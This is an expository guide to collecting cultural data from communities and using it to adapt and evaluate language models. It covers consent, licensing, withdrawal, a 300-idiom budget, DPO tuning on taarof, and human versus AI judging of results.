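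Details about the speaker make an item more useful but also make the speaker easier to identify. In a small town, "woman, 70s, retired teacher, tells stories at the church" is enough to identify someone. The team can put a code number on each item and keep names in a separate file that only community staff can open. Native Nations Institute's *The World's First Indigenous Data Standard* presents IEEE 2890-2025, a recommended practice for one part of this work, recording where data about Indigenous peoples came from.

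### When reviewers disagree

For the items that people checked, Stepanyan and colleagues at Google asked three native annotators and accepted an item if any one of them said yes, to keep things that only some regions know. The Igbo team, Uzor and colleagues, instead changed or removed any item on which their native speakers could not agree.

To see the drawbacks of each rule, suppose that a third of speakers know a genuine local expression, and that any reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting an error. If each of the three reviewers independently says yes with probability *p*, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − (1 − *p*)³.

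| Rule | Genuine local expression accepted | Error accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At least one yes | 70% | 27% |
| At least two | 26% | 3% |
| All three | 4% | 0.1% |

No threshold does well on both counts, because a vote records "I have never heard this" and "this is wrong" as the same answer. Reviewers should be able to give these answers separately, so that an expression Ebonyi speakers know and Imo speakers don't can stay in the collection with a regional label. CAB-Igbo's multiple-choice questions have the same correct option for both states, so they can't show whether a model knows how the two differ.

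### Pay

Aya gave volunteers points on a public leaderboard, two for a new example and up to three for improving an existing one. Relying on volunteers keeps a project of that scale affordable and appeals to people who care about their language. But it also favors people who can spare the time, and Singh and colleagues list the time volunteering takes as one possible reason for uneven participation.

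Contributors tend to produce more of whatever a project rewards. Halfway through one project, the organizers added a quality score, with guidelines that urged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Answers became noticeably longer. Longer answers may help a model explain photosynthesis, but rewarding them is a poor incentive in a community that values saying little.

Paying by the item has a similar problem, because it favors quick work. One Aya contributor submitted 3,684 examples but did not write the prompts as questions or instructions. Paying by the hour is fairer to an elder who spends twenty minutes remembering who used to say something, as long as someone checks the work early. Some communities may prefer that part of the money go to a school or a language program. Stepanyan et al. and Uzor et al. both say they paid contributors fairly, but neither gives a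 rate, so later projects can't use theirs as a guide.

### Choosing a license

A funder may have chosen the license before anyone asks the community, so a team should read its grant agreement before promising contributors a choice. Creative Commons, which publishes the best-known open licenses, notes that funders often require either CC BY, which lets anyone reuse material if they credit the source, or CC0, which doesn't require credit. It also acknowledges that its licenses can't prevent extractive reuse once the content is open.

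Open licenses can help speakers of a neglected language. Aya's license allows commercial use, so any developer can train on its Malagasy examples without negotiating, and Malagasy speakers may get better products. But the same terms don't benefit everyone equally. As Tarkowski (2026) argues in *NOODL*, a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company may have equal rights to a dataset, but only the company has the computers and money to build a product from it quickly.

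Under the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, users in countries that the World Bank doesn't classify as high-income get ordinary open terms, which require them to credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. Users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit that the dataset's owners specify, such as money, access to computers or training. By April 2026, only one dataset used the license, a collection of speech in Dholuo, which about five million people in Kenya speak. Its contributors chose the license in workshops.

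The dividing line is crude, because a small university in Portugal would owe a benefit while a large AI company in China would not. Esethu, a related license from the South African lab Lelapa AI, draws the line around Africa instead.

Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga license, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, depends more on how the data is used than on where. Contributors keep ownership, and users may work with the data only for the benefit of Māori people. According to The Spinoff, the license prohibits uses such as discrimination and surveillance. Restricting use by purpose is probably closer to what many contributors care about, but it is harder to prove or disprove that a project benefits Māori people than to check a country's income.

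Several other tools set out how to make decisions. The CARE principles for Indigenous data are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Canada's First Nations have their own principles of ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP). The First Peoples' Cultural Council says AI developers frequently violate them. CODI's framework combines governance with technical and cultural requirements.

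A data commons goes further by letting members jointly decide who may use their data. UNESCO, Microsoft and the research group GovLab held a meeting on the idea in New York in September 2026, and they support a six-month training program for five or six Indigenous-led projects. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) points out that none of this is binding and that communities still have less money and bargaining power than the companies they deal with, including Microsoft. *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, by Verhulst, Harris and colleagues, calls data commons a middle path between exclusion from technology and extraction by it, and warns against imposing one form of governance on everyone.

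### What remains enforceable after training

Deleting an example after training doesn't reverse its effect on the model, and none of these tools supplies a technical way to do so. What they can still do is limited:

| Tool | What a community can enforce after training |
|---|---|
| CARE principles | Nothing directly. A funder or university that has adopted them can refuse further support. |
| Kaitiakitanga license | Te Hiku Media can deny further access and could act against a user who broke the terms. It can also withdraw models that it runs itself. |
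| Nwulite Obodo license | The owners can demand the promised benefit from a user they know about. They first have to discover the use. |
| CODI's framework | Nothing directly. It can help a community decide what to put in a contract. |
| Data commons | Members can stop supplying data and enforce any contract they have signed. |

Tarkowski regards enforcement as a central weakness of benefit-sharing licenses, since someone has to keep monitoring how people use the data. Monitoring is very hard for text. If a closed model uses a proverb well, the dataset's owners can't easily tell whether it learned the proverb from their data or somewhere else. Copyright generally protects recordings and written examples but not a short saying in common use, so it does little to protect the proverb itself.

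A community can best protect its data by controlling who receives it before training begins. Te Hiku Media is well placed to do this because it holds the archive, trains the models and decides when to release them. A community without engineers could let a developer train on a computer the community controls, or hand over the data in parts as the developer meets its obligations. Both options are slower than sending a file, and some developers will refuse them.

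### Withdrawal

Before contributors agree to take part, they need to know what withdrawing their material later can achieve. A team can promise to remove an item from its own files at any time, but it can't honestly promise to remove the item's influence from a model that strangers have already downloaded.

A project can let contributors withdraw their recordings only before a deadline, or at any time. Developers like a deadline because the dataset then stays fixed and others can repeat their experiments. A right to withdraw at any time respects people who change their minds once they see what the model does. A reasonable compromise gives contributors perhaps two months between recording and first training to listen to what they said. If they withdraw a recording after that, the developer removes it from the dataset and excludes it from all future training runs. The contract also sets a date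 by which the developer must retire models trained on the old version of the dataset.

This works only if the team has kept the code numbers and a list of everyone who received a copy. The team also needs rules for shared material. If one of four people withdraws from a recorded conversation, the others' replies may no longer make sense without her lines, so the team might have to drop the whole recording. When a storyteller dies, her family should know who makes the decision.

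### A plan for 300 idioms

The cost of a small collection is easy to estimate, but the estimate depends on guesses about how fast people work. Suppose 12 contributors describe 300 idioms in total and write four scenes for each idiom: two fitting uses with different speakers, one literal use and one wrong use. If an idiom has no plausible literal use, they write a third fitting scene instead. Two reviewers check all 1,200 scenes. Everyone earns $25 an hour, a figure chosen only for this example.

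| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings about purpose and terms | 14 people, two meetings of 2 hours | 56 |
| Describing the idioms | 10 minutes each | 50 |
| Creating the scenes | 6 minutes each | 120 |
| Review | 3 minutes per scene for each reviewer | 120 |
| Discussing disagreements | 20% of scenes, 5 minutes, 3 people | 60 |
| Coordination and records | Fixed allowance | 100 |
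| Total | | 506 |

Pay totals $12,650, or about $42 per idiom. Each contributor works roughly 20 hours and each reviewer 84. If each scene takes 12 minutes instead of 6, perhaps because people speak the scenes and someone has to transcribe the recordings, the total rises to $15,650. Travel, equipment and legal advice would be extra.

The team should set aside some idioms for testing before any training, perhaps 100 of the 300, along with all their scenes. If it set aside only one scene per idiom, the model could train on an idiom's other three scenes and then handle the fourth correctly because it had already seen the idiom.

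### Synthetic data as a substitute

A language model could write all 1,200 scenes in minutes for almost nothing. Chakraborty and colleagues describe two main ways of building cultural datasets. Either a model generates or expands the material and people check it, or people work from books, images and local websites.

This plan would save little. Suppose a contributor needs 2 minutes to check a model's scene and 6 minutes to rewrite a bad one. If *r* is the share that needs rewriting, each scene takes 2 + 6*r* minutes on average, compared with 6 from scratch, so the model saves time only if *r* is below two-thirds. If half the scenes needed changes, as with GPT-4.1's Egyptian sentences, the plan would save 20 hours, or $500 out of $12,650. If nearly all of them did, as with GPT-5's Yoruba dialogues, it would take about 40 hours more than writing from scratch. If a better model's scenes needed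 rewriting only a tenth of the time, the plan would save 68 hours. Even then, the meetings, reviews and discussions, which make up much of the budget, would cost the same.

Google used a model for SCALE because the collection was very large. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated up to 300 items for each country and topic. The researchers then ranked the items by how often they appeared in web searches and had people check only the least popular 30%, reasoning that items the model had made up were more likely to be obscure. Stepanyan and colleagues acknowledge that the other 70% may contain errors. For idioms and stories, this check would miss stereotypes that outsiders often repeat, because they would rank as popular.

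Te Hiku Media had more success with synthetic speech. To repair the model that wrote "haka mua", its engineers added about 90 hours of real recordings with regional accents and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. They made both changes together, so it is unknown how much each contributed. But they were correcting a specific fault, they had real speech from the region, and their specialists could tell whether it was fixed.

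Model-written scenes may be most useful for the mistakes they contain. A contributor who can't think of a wrong use for a proverb can read five scenes by a model and say which ones no member of the community would accept, and why. The team should show her the model's scenes only after she has supplied her own examples, because the Indian and American writers in the experiment shifted toward the model's suggestions.

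## Adapting the model

Once a team has its scenes, recordings and stories, it can add them to the prompt without changing the model, or it can train the model further. In retrieval, a program searches an archive for passages related to the user's request and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Continued pretraining, which changes the model most, resumes the first stage of training using a large collection of text from one language or community.

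| Method | What it needs | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting in the community's language | A model that already knows the language and the norm | Almost none | The model writes the language badly |
| Examples in the prompt | About a dozen good examples | More text to process with every request | The model copies the examples' tone or subject |
| Retrieval from a community archive | A searchable archive with notes on use | Search software and someone to maintain the archive | The search finds the wrong item or exposes a private one |
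| Supervised fine-tuning | Hundreds or thousands of prompts with good answers | A few rented processors, for a small model | The model memorizes the examples or loses other skills |
| Preference tuning | A better and a worse answer to each prompt | The same, plus people's time to compare answers | The model learns the judges' quirks |
| Continued pretraining | A very large amount of running text | By far the highest | The community has too little text |

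The first three are easier to undo. If a contributor withdraws a story, the team can delete it from the prompt or the archive, and it won't affect the next answer.

### Teaching Llama 3 taarof

Sadr and colleagues tried several of these methods to adapt Llama 3 8B to one norm, taarof. They divided TaarofBench into 345 training scenarios and 105 test scenarios. They kept each original scenario in the same set as its two variations, so the model never trained on a near copy of a test scenario. The test therefore covers only 35 original situations.

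The researchers built 532 training instances from the training scenarios. They collected replies from the five models they had tested and labeled each reply appropriate or inappropriate, using the same method as in the test. GPT-4 wrote additional good and bad replies, which they filtered by hand.

For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model on scenarios paired with appropriate replies. For preference tuning, they used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs both an appropriate and an inappropriate reply to each scenario. In both cases they trained only an adapter, a small set of numbers added to the model, and left the model's original numbers unchanged. This makes training much cheaper, and the DPO software was free.

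| Llama 3 8B on the test scenarios | Taarof called for (78) | Taarof out of place (27) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 37.2% | 63.0% | 43.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% | 63.8% |
| After DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |

In the study by Sadr and colleagues, the baseline model scored 37.2% on scenarios that called for taarof. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score by 21.8 percentage points (a 59% relative increase), and DPO raised it by 42.3 points (114%). The DPO score of 79.5% is close to the native speakers' 81.8%, although the native speakers answered a different selection of 30 scenarios.

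Supervised fine-tuning did little better than simply putting examples in the prompt. With 12 examples, the untrained model had already reached 57.6%, about one scenario out of 78 fewer than the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model had apparently memorized much of its training material, since it got 95.0% of the training scenarios right but only 63.8% of the test scenarios. The DPO model got 74.1% of the training scenarios and 77.1% of the test scenarios right. The two runs also differed in other ways, including the number of passes through the data (ten for supervised fine-tuning and three for DPO), so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the method itself.

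Both versions did better than before where taarof was out of place, so neither had simply learned to refuse everything. But those gains amount to only four scenarios for supervised fine-tuning and two for DPO. Both versions also still missed subtler cases. For example, when an elderly relative asked where the family should go for New Year, the fine-tuned model immediately proposed a fireworks display, though a young guest should let the elders speak first.

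### What DPO optimizes

DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. For one pair of replies, it calculates

Loss = −log σ( *β* × [ log( *p*(*g*) / *p*₀(*g*) ) − log( *p*(*b*) / *p*₀(*b*) ) ] ).

Here *g* is the better reply and *b* the worse one. The model in training gives them the probabilities *p*(*g*) and *p*(*b*), and the frozen copy gives them *p*₀(*g*) and *p*₀(*b*). The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. The developer chooses *β*. A larger *β* usually keeps the model closer to the original, because a smaller change is enough to bring the loss near zero.

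When the taxi driver says "Be my guest this time," the better reply is "No, please, let me pay" and the worse one is "That's very kind, thank you." Suppose the original model gives the better reply a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the worse one 20 in 1,000. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log(0.5), or about 0.69 in natural logarithms.

Suppose training makes the better reply four times as likely and the worse reply half as likely. The bracket becomes log 4 − log ½ = log 8, or about 2.08. With *β* at 0.1, a common setting, the loss falls to about 0.59. The replies now have probabilities of 4 and 10 in 1,000, so if these were the only two replies, the passenger would still accept the free ride more often than not. Further training would have to raise the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one.

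The loss depends only on how the two ratios compare, so it can stay the same even if both replies become less likely. If the better reply became half as likely and the worse one fell to a sixteenth of its original probability, the bracket would again be log 8. The probability they lost would go to other replies, which nobody has judged.

The formula doesn't refer to taarof either. If the better replies in the training data were usually longer, the model could lower its loss partly by writing longer replies. In a good pair, therefore, the two replies differ in whether they follow the norm and in as little else as possible.

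### GPT-4 as author and judge

In this experiment, GPT-4 wrote the variations on the original scenarios, supplied training pairs and judged the final replies. If GPT-4 is wrong about how a taarof refusal sounds, the adapted model could learn the error and then score well for repeating it.

The problem is limited because GPT-4 only had to check replies against written expectations, and its judgments usually matched human ones. But a reply can meet the written expectation and still be strange. In one test, two friends are buying popcorn at a cinema, and the user offers to pay because the other friend paid last time. The DPO model insists on paying, as it should, but adds, "You're a guest in our home, it's the least I can do." GPT-4 passed this reply, although the friends are not in anyone's home.

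The 42.3-point gain is good evidence that the model learned to refuse, insist and play down compliments when the norm requires it, but weaker evidence that an Iranian would find the replies natural.

### Preferences from native speakers

People can make the comparisons instead. *CARE* (Guo, Naous et al., 2025) collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese cultures, with 31,700 answers that native speakers rated from 1 to 10. Most questions came from existing datasets. Because these contained little about social norms and everyday assumptions, students living abroad added 646 questions, many inspired by online posts about culture shock. Such posts are a good way to find norms that people at home follow without mentioning them.

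For each training question, the researchers paired the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one. They then used DPO to train four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on these pairs. They tested each model on 150 questions per culture. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10 by comparing them with human reference answers, and its scores correlated strongly with those of native annotators (0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

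Average scores rose for all four models in all three languages, by between 0.01 and 1.10 points. The largest gain took Llama 3.1 8B from 3.78 to 4.88 in Chinese. Two of the test's five categories are close to the subject of idioms and conversation, although they ask for explanations and advice:

- Social norms: scores rose in all 12 combinations of model and language, by an average of 0.38 points.
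- Language, proverbs and slang: scores rose in nine combinations and fell in three, with an average gain of 0.17 points.

Each category had only 30 questions per language, so the small changes are uncertain. The difference still makes sense, because a model can learn from a few hundred comparisons to give advice that people at home would recognize, but a comparison about one proverb won't teach it the meaning of another.

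A model with a weak grasp of a culture may or may not improve with preference tuning, so a team should test its own model on a small batch first. Guo and colleagues conclude that models with a stronger grasp benefit more, and Mistral 7B fits this pattern, since it started low and barely improved. But Llama 3.1 8B started nearly as low in Chinese and gained more than any other model.

Supervised fine-tuning on the CARE questions and reference answers gave much worse results. It lowered the average score in seven of the 12 combinations, and Qwen 2.5 7B's Chinese score fell from 7.29 to 5.40. Fine-tuning on general instruction data caused similar drops, so the problem may be retraining a finished assistant this way rather than the cultural content.

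Cultural comparisons also tended to be more useful than general ones. In Japanese, Gemma 2 9B scored 5.28 after training on CARE, which has 757 Japanese training questions, and 5.06 after training on 12,900 general comparisons. With the number of comparisons fixed, Llama did best on Chinese and Arab culture when half concerned the local culture and half concerned others. Perhaps the contrast helps a model learn what is specific to each culture.

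Only two annotators supplied the main ratings for Arab culture, which spans many countries. Another annotator's ratings of a sample agreed well with theirs, but a larger group might reveal regional differences that two people can't.

### What an archive could supply

None of these experiments used retrieval from a community archive, but CARE hints at where it would help. Guo and colleagues searched Google for each test question, had GPT-4o score each of the top ten pages as if it were an answer, and kept the best score. They also asked native speakers whether they knew the answer without looking it up.

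| Question type | Best web page (out of 10): Chinese / Arabic / Japanese | Answers that native speakers knew: Chinese / Arab / Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | 2.7 / 2.3 / 2.6 | 96% / 100% / 87% |
| Language, proverbs and slang | 6.5 / 7.2 / 3.0 | 56% / 20% / 23% |

Almost everyone knew the social norms, but the web pages rarely explained them. The reverse was true of questions about Chinese and Arabic proverbs and slang. An ordinary web search might therefore supply the meaning of a proverb, while a norm like taarof needs an archive that community members have deliberately created. The web scores are low partly because a single page seldom answers a question directly, and a model could have pieced together an answer from several pages.

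Retrieval has a good chance of working for idioms. Proprietary models were almost perfect in Almheiri and colleagues' test when the prompt supplied the meaning. But a model writing a story has to find a proverb that suits the scene, and the two may share no words. If an archive records who says a proverb and on what occasion, the search can match those details to the scene.

An archive can also enforce conditions that training can't. If it releases Coyote stories only in winter, the model won't receive them in July, though it could still repeat one it learned elsewhere. This control also depends on the community being able to trust whoever runs the model, because each retrieved passage goes to the model with the user's request.

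### The Culture Funnel experiments

After auditing training data, Sahu and colleagues tested whether existing data contains enough cultural material for a team with few examples of its own. They used versions of Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, and translated 50,000 English prompts from the Dolci instruction data into 66 other languages, producing 3.1 million examples.

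The first experiment trained Tiny Aya Global, a finished assistant, on only the 15% of examples that the tagger had labeled as cultural. The second experiment started from the pretrained version of the model and used all 3.1 million examples. It trained one copy on the plain examples and another on examples with the tags attached.

The tags appeared between the prompt and the answer. The researchers removed the prompt tags from half of the examples so that the model could learn to supply tags itself. If asked about a guest's manners in Zimbabwe, such a model might first tag the question as concerning social behavior and Zimbabwe, then answer it.

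| Test | Finished assistant | Change after training on cultural examples | Model trained on all data, no tags | Change with tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd (etiquette) | 70.8 | +0.2 | 65.4 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD (everyday cultural knowledge) | 32.8 | −0.8 | 30.0 | −1.0 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 60.1 | −5.0 | 55.1 | 0.0 |
| Global MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.5 | −1.6 | 44.9 | +2.3 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 67.0 | 0.0 | 41.3 | +6.0 |

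All figures are percentages of correct answers, and changes are in percentage points. Each question in NormAd consists of a small social scene and a choice of whether the behavior is acceptable, unacceptable or neither.

The outcomes differ partly because the first experiment compares a finished assistant before and after extra training, while the second compares two new assistants trained on the same examples. The finished assistant had already learned from a larger and better-tuned mixture of data, so it had less to gain, and training on a narrow selection can make a model worse at whatever the selection leaves out. In the second experiment, the tagged assistant was trained on as much mathematics as the other.

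The missing mathematics data may not explain the whole drop on MGSM, because the untagged model in the second experiment was trained on the full data, including mathematics, and also scored 55.1. The translated Dolci data may be a poorer source of mathematical skill than whatever data Tiny Aya Global was trained on.

The table also makes the 8.0-point gain look more broadly supported than it is. The gain comes from questions asked in several languages, which the model answered directly. On English questions it was 2.8 points. When the researchers told the models to reason step by step, the tagged version did worse than the untagged one, scoring 64.7 across languages compared with 68.6. The tags covered subject, task, place and language as well as culture, so it isn't clear which helped. All the results come from single runs.

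Tags still seem worth trying for a team that trains its own assistant, because they require no new writing. They can't add a proverb or a norm that the data never contained, as the drop on BLEnD illustrates. Sahu and colleagues suggest that people adapting a finished assistant may do better with purpose-made data than with a filtered general collection.

### No reliable formula for choosing data

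Teams could save money if they could tell which data will work before training on it. In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Large Language Models*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to predict this, using 32 Arabic, Japanese and Chinese datasets. They measured features such as the variety of words and how similar the examples were in meaning, then combined these into three summary scores for each language. They fine-tuned three models on each dataset and tested them on cultural knowledge, values and norms.

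Some scores correlated strongly with success in particular cases, but none did so across languages, tests and models. With only 9 to 13 datasets per language and many correlations to examine, a few strong ones would turn up by chance.

The researchers then chose high- or low-scoring examples within a dataset and compared them with random selections of the same size. A selection won if it beat the random one on more tests than it lost. The chosen examples won 85 of 270 comparisons, lost 62 and tied 123. The clearest pattern in Arabic is hard to use because, for one of the summary scores, high-scoring and low-scoring examples both won more comparisons than they lost (nine to two and eight to three).

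Masoud and colleagues conclude that the value of training data also depends partly on the model. One selection from CIDAR, an Arabic instruction dataset, gave the DeepSeek model its largest improvement in Arabic and the Llama model its largest decline. A team that changes its model should therefore expect to repeat its tests, even if its data stays the same.

### Continued pretraining and regional models

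A few hundred preference comparisons can't make up for too little training text in a language. CARE shows this with the Swallow models, whose developers continued pretraining Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on Japanese text and then instruction-tuned them in Japanese. Guo and colleagues added preference tuning. The scores are out of 10.

| Model and questions | Original | Swallow version | Swallow plus CARE |
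|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all questions | 2.63 | 5.69 | 6.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, language, proverbs and slang | 1.97 | 4.63 | 5.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B, all questions | 5.09 | 6.51 | 6.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, language, proverbs and slang | 2.33 | 5.10 | 5.50 |

Preference tuning without the extra Japanese text lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on language, proverbs and slang to 1.67. With both the tuning and the text, the 8B model's overall score was higher than the original Llama 3.3 70B's 5.82. The comparison can't separate the effects of continued pretraining and Japanese instruction tuning, but together they did far more for language, proverbs and slang than preference tuning alone.

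Most communities can't follow this route because they have far less written text than there is in Japanese. The results for India are also much less encouraging. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models that developers had built or adapted for India, including Sarvam-M and Krutrim-2, with six global ones, including GPT-4o. The comparison used two surveys of values and two tests of customs, including NormAd. The Indian models matched Indian answers no better than the global models did. On values, the average American respondent was closer to Indian opinion than any of the Indian models was. Training for India sometimes made a model worse than the global model it came from, and changing the prompt barely helped.

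The researchers also had 115 Indian participants write short texts, including one about a favorite festival, with suggestions from an Indian or a global model. Both kinds of model pushed the writing toward Western or exoticized descriptions, much as GPT-4o had in the 2024 experiment with Indian and American writers.

The Japanese and Indian findings can both be right because they come from tests of different things. CARE tests knowledge of Japan with questions in Japanese, and a model trained on more Japanese text will answer more of them correctly. The Indian surveys test whether a model's opinions match those of the population. A model could explain every Hindi proverb correctly and still fail them. The customs tests are more like CARE, but they contain few questions about India (46 on cultural knowledge and 29 on etiquette).

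Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of culturally grounded data, above all in pretraining. This is plausible, but their study didn't test it, because they compared finished models without varying the training data. Their writing experiment is the most relevant part for a storytelling project, and it suggests that a model labelled as local still needs testing.

### What each method has improved

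Most of these experiments measured knowledge or single replies. Adding the earlier results on prompting gives an uneven picture.

| Method | Idioms | Conversation | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community's language in the prompt | No clear gain | Large gains on taarof for the bigger models | No clear gain |
| Examples or cultural knowledge in the prompt | Near-perfect understanding when the prompt gives the meaning; mixed results from worked examples | A gain of about 20 points on taarof | Usually better ratings for relevance and fluency in English, with no evidence about plot |
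| Retrieval from a community archive | Untested; web results are promising for meanings | Untested | Untested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No separate result | A gain of 21.8 points on taarof; better etiquette judgments with tagged data | Untested |
| Preference tuning | Small, inconsistent gains in explaining proverbs and slang | A gain of 42.3 points on taarof; small gains on questions about norms | Untested |
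| Continued pretraining | Large gains in explaining Japanese expressions, combined with instruction tuning | Gains on questions about Japanese norms | No improvement from regional models in the Indian writing experiment |

No entry in the idiom column shows a model using an idiom at the right moment. DPO suits this problem because it can use examples of misuse. In the 300-idiom plan, each wrong-use scene could provide a pair in which the worse reply uses the proverb and the better one doesn't. Scenes where the proverb fits would provide pairs with the preference reversed, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid proverbs altogether. With 100 idioms held back for testing, the other 200 would supply 800 scenes, more than the 532 instances in the taarof experiment.

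The stories column is the weakest, and the taarof method won't transfer to it easily. Two versions of a one- or two-sentence reply to a taxi driver can differ in a single act, while two stories differ in many ways. If annotators prefer a story in which a thief learns a trade at a bakery over one in which he goes to jail, the model might learn to favor rehabilitation, or it might just learn to mention bakeries. Writers could reduce this problem by changing one event in a story and leaving the rest nearly the same. These pairs would be slow to write, and it is unknown how many a model would need.

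### Teaching a model to notice and ask

Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, think that adapting models to one culture after another is the wrong goal. People belong to overlapping groups defined by region, age, religion, work and interests, and these groups keep changing. However many groups a developer covers, some users will belong to others. Saha and colleagues propose training models to recognize unfamiliar norms and find out about them. They call this ability meta-cultural competence, a term borrowed from research on how people communicate across cultures.

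They illustrate the idea with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. Two pairs of friends with different conversational habits send messages across it, and after enough listening, the octopus can imitate the people at one end. Then a third pair arrives with habits it has never observed. The octopus could ignore them, which denies service to newcomers, or bluff using the old patterns and soon sound incoherent. It could stop to listen at regular intervals, which is roughly what developers do when they fine-tune on new cultural data, but newcomers may arrive between intervals. The researchers favor a fourth strategy, in which the octopus notices that the pattern has changed and learns the new one quickly while keeping the conversation going.

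This requires two abilities. The first is variational awareness, which means the model should recognize that an answer varies between cultures even if it doesn't have each culture's answer. The second is explication and negotiation, in which the whole system states its assumptions and what it may be missing, then asks the user for the rest in as few questions as possible.

Saha and colleagues measure the first ability with entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over several answers. Suppose the question is which side of the road people drive on. About two-thirds of countries drive on the right, so without a country the entropy should be

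−(⅔ log₂ ⅔ + ⅓ log₂ ⅓) ≈ 0.92.

Once Kenya is specified in the question, there is only one correct answer, so the entropy should fall to 0. If a model has variational awareness, its entropy should at least drop.

They tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with 25 questions about five countries. Naming the country lowered the entropy for only 12 of the 25 questions when the country was India or the United States, 10 when it was China or Kenya, and 6 when it was Iran. The measure is imperfect, since a model with little information about Iran should be less certain once the question mentions it. The experiment is a small demonstration on an older model, and the researchers didn't train a system with either ability.

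A related experiment suggests that larger models also have difficulty noticing phrases that depend on cultural knowledge. MBZUAI's *What LLMs get wrong about culture — and how to fix them* (2025), an article from the Abu Dhabi university where the three researchers work, describes a test in which readers from India, Mexico and the United States marked such phrases in 57 book reviews. One example was "topper", an Indian term for the best student in a class. GPT-4o found 65% of the marked phrases, but only 49% of those it flagged were correct, so a chatbot that asked a question about every phrase it flagged would be tiresome.

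The proposal is still attractive for small communities, which may never have enough training data. Like a switch for AAE, it gives users a say but also more work, since they would have to explain their community before getting help.

The two approaches can work together, since a model that asks a good question must still be able to act on the answer. Asking suits some tasks better than others. A passenger who asks the taxi driver whether his offer is taarof has already broken the norm. A storytelling tool could ask a Roadville resident before it starts whether the story has to be true, but it would first need some indication that the answer might be yes.

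## Having community members judge the result

GPT-4, acting as the judge, accepted the taarof reply that treated a friend at a cinema as a guest at home. A person from the community would probably have objected. Automatic tests are cheap enough to run after every change to a model, but the question format, the wording of the options or a lenient judge can raise a score even when the model has not improved.

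### Picking an answer and explaining it

Uzor and colleagues show how much a multiple-choice format can overstate a model's ability. They gave eight models the questions in CAB-Igbo, their test of Igbo culture, once with four answers to choose from and once without answer options, when the model had to explain the point in two to four sentences. An Igbo linguist, who didn't know which model had written each explanation, marked the explanations for 59 questions from 0 to 2 on accuracy, depth, language and suitability.

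On those questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right answer 87.0% of the time, but only 2.3% of its explanations were fully accurate. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model, chose the right answer 97.2% of the time, and 26.0% of its explanations were fully accurate. GPT-4o mini's explanations averaged 0.062 out of 2 for accuracy, so only about 4% can have been even partly right, although all of them received full marks for language.

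The two formats can also lead a team to different remedies. Llama 3.3 70B's explanations were no more accurate in English than when the question was in Igbo, so it had hardly learned the customs in either language. But on the full test, it chose correctly 99.0% of the time in English and 46.1% when both the instructions and the questions were in Igbo. A team that saw only those scores might conclude that the model knew the customs and needed better Igbo.

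The wrong options probably made the questions easier for the models. For example, the one that recommends "absolute egalitarianism" for the family-sharing proverb is easy to reject without knowing the proverb. The linguist may also have been strict, since the guidelines said to give the lower mark when in doubt. The marks for accuracy and depth were identical on every answer, so the linguist may not have judged the two separately. Uzor and colleagues plan to add a second marker.

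### Survey answers that change with the wording

A model's answers to a survey of values depend on the form of the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or had the model reply with a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. A model could therefore appear to move from one country's opinions toward another's just because the options were reversed.

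Leaving out a neutral option can have an even larger effect. GPT-4o favored some countries over others when it had to say whose lives it valued more, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison where that option was available. This doesn't prove that the model is unbiased, since it may only have learned that neutrality is the safe reply. Khan and colleagues still see some value in surveys, but they recommend that researchers settle the design before seeing any results. A team can also run its survey in several forms and ignore any improvement smaller than the differences between their results.

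### When a model grades another model

Uzor and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the other seven models' explanations. Its average score for language was 1.58, close to the linguist's 1.49, but for cultural accuracy it gave 0.57 and the linguist gave 0.05.

Newer AI judges do better, at least with help. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) compared five models' scores with native experts' scores for 302 replies about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. One question asked what Iraqis call their 25,000- and 10,000-dinar notes, whose everyday names come from the colors red and green. Replies earned points for correct content and lost points for errors. GPT-5.4's scores differed from the experts' by 10.2 percentage points on average, and Grok 4.3's by 13.0. Four of the five models were too lenient overall, and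 all five judged culture less accurately than language.

An expert had already read each reply and listed its errors in the marking scheme, so these judges only had to confirm the errors. A team that uses a model to save the expert's time won't have such a list.

Accuracy also varies between communities. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had people from five African communities rate AI-generated stories, then compared their average ratings with those of five AI judges. The maximum in both columns is 1.

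| Community | Agreement among human raters | Correlation of AI judges with the human average |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 0.81 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Luo | 0.60–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |
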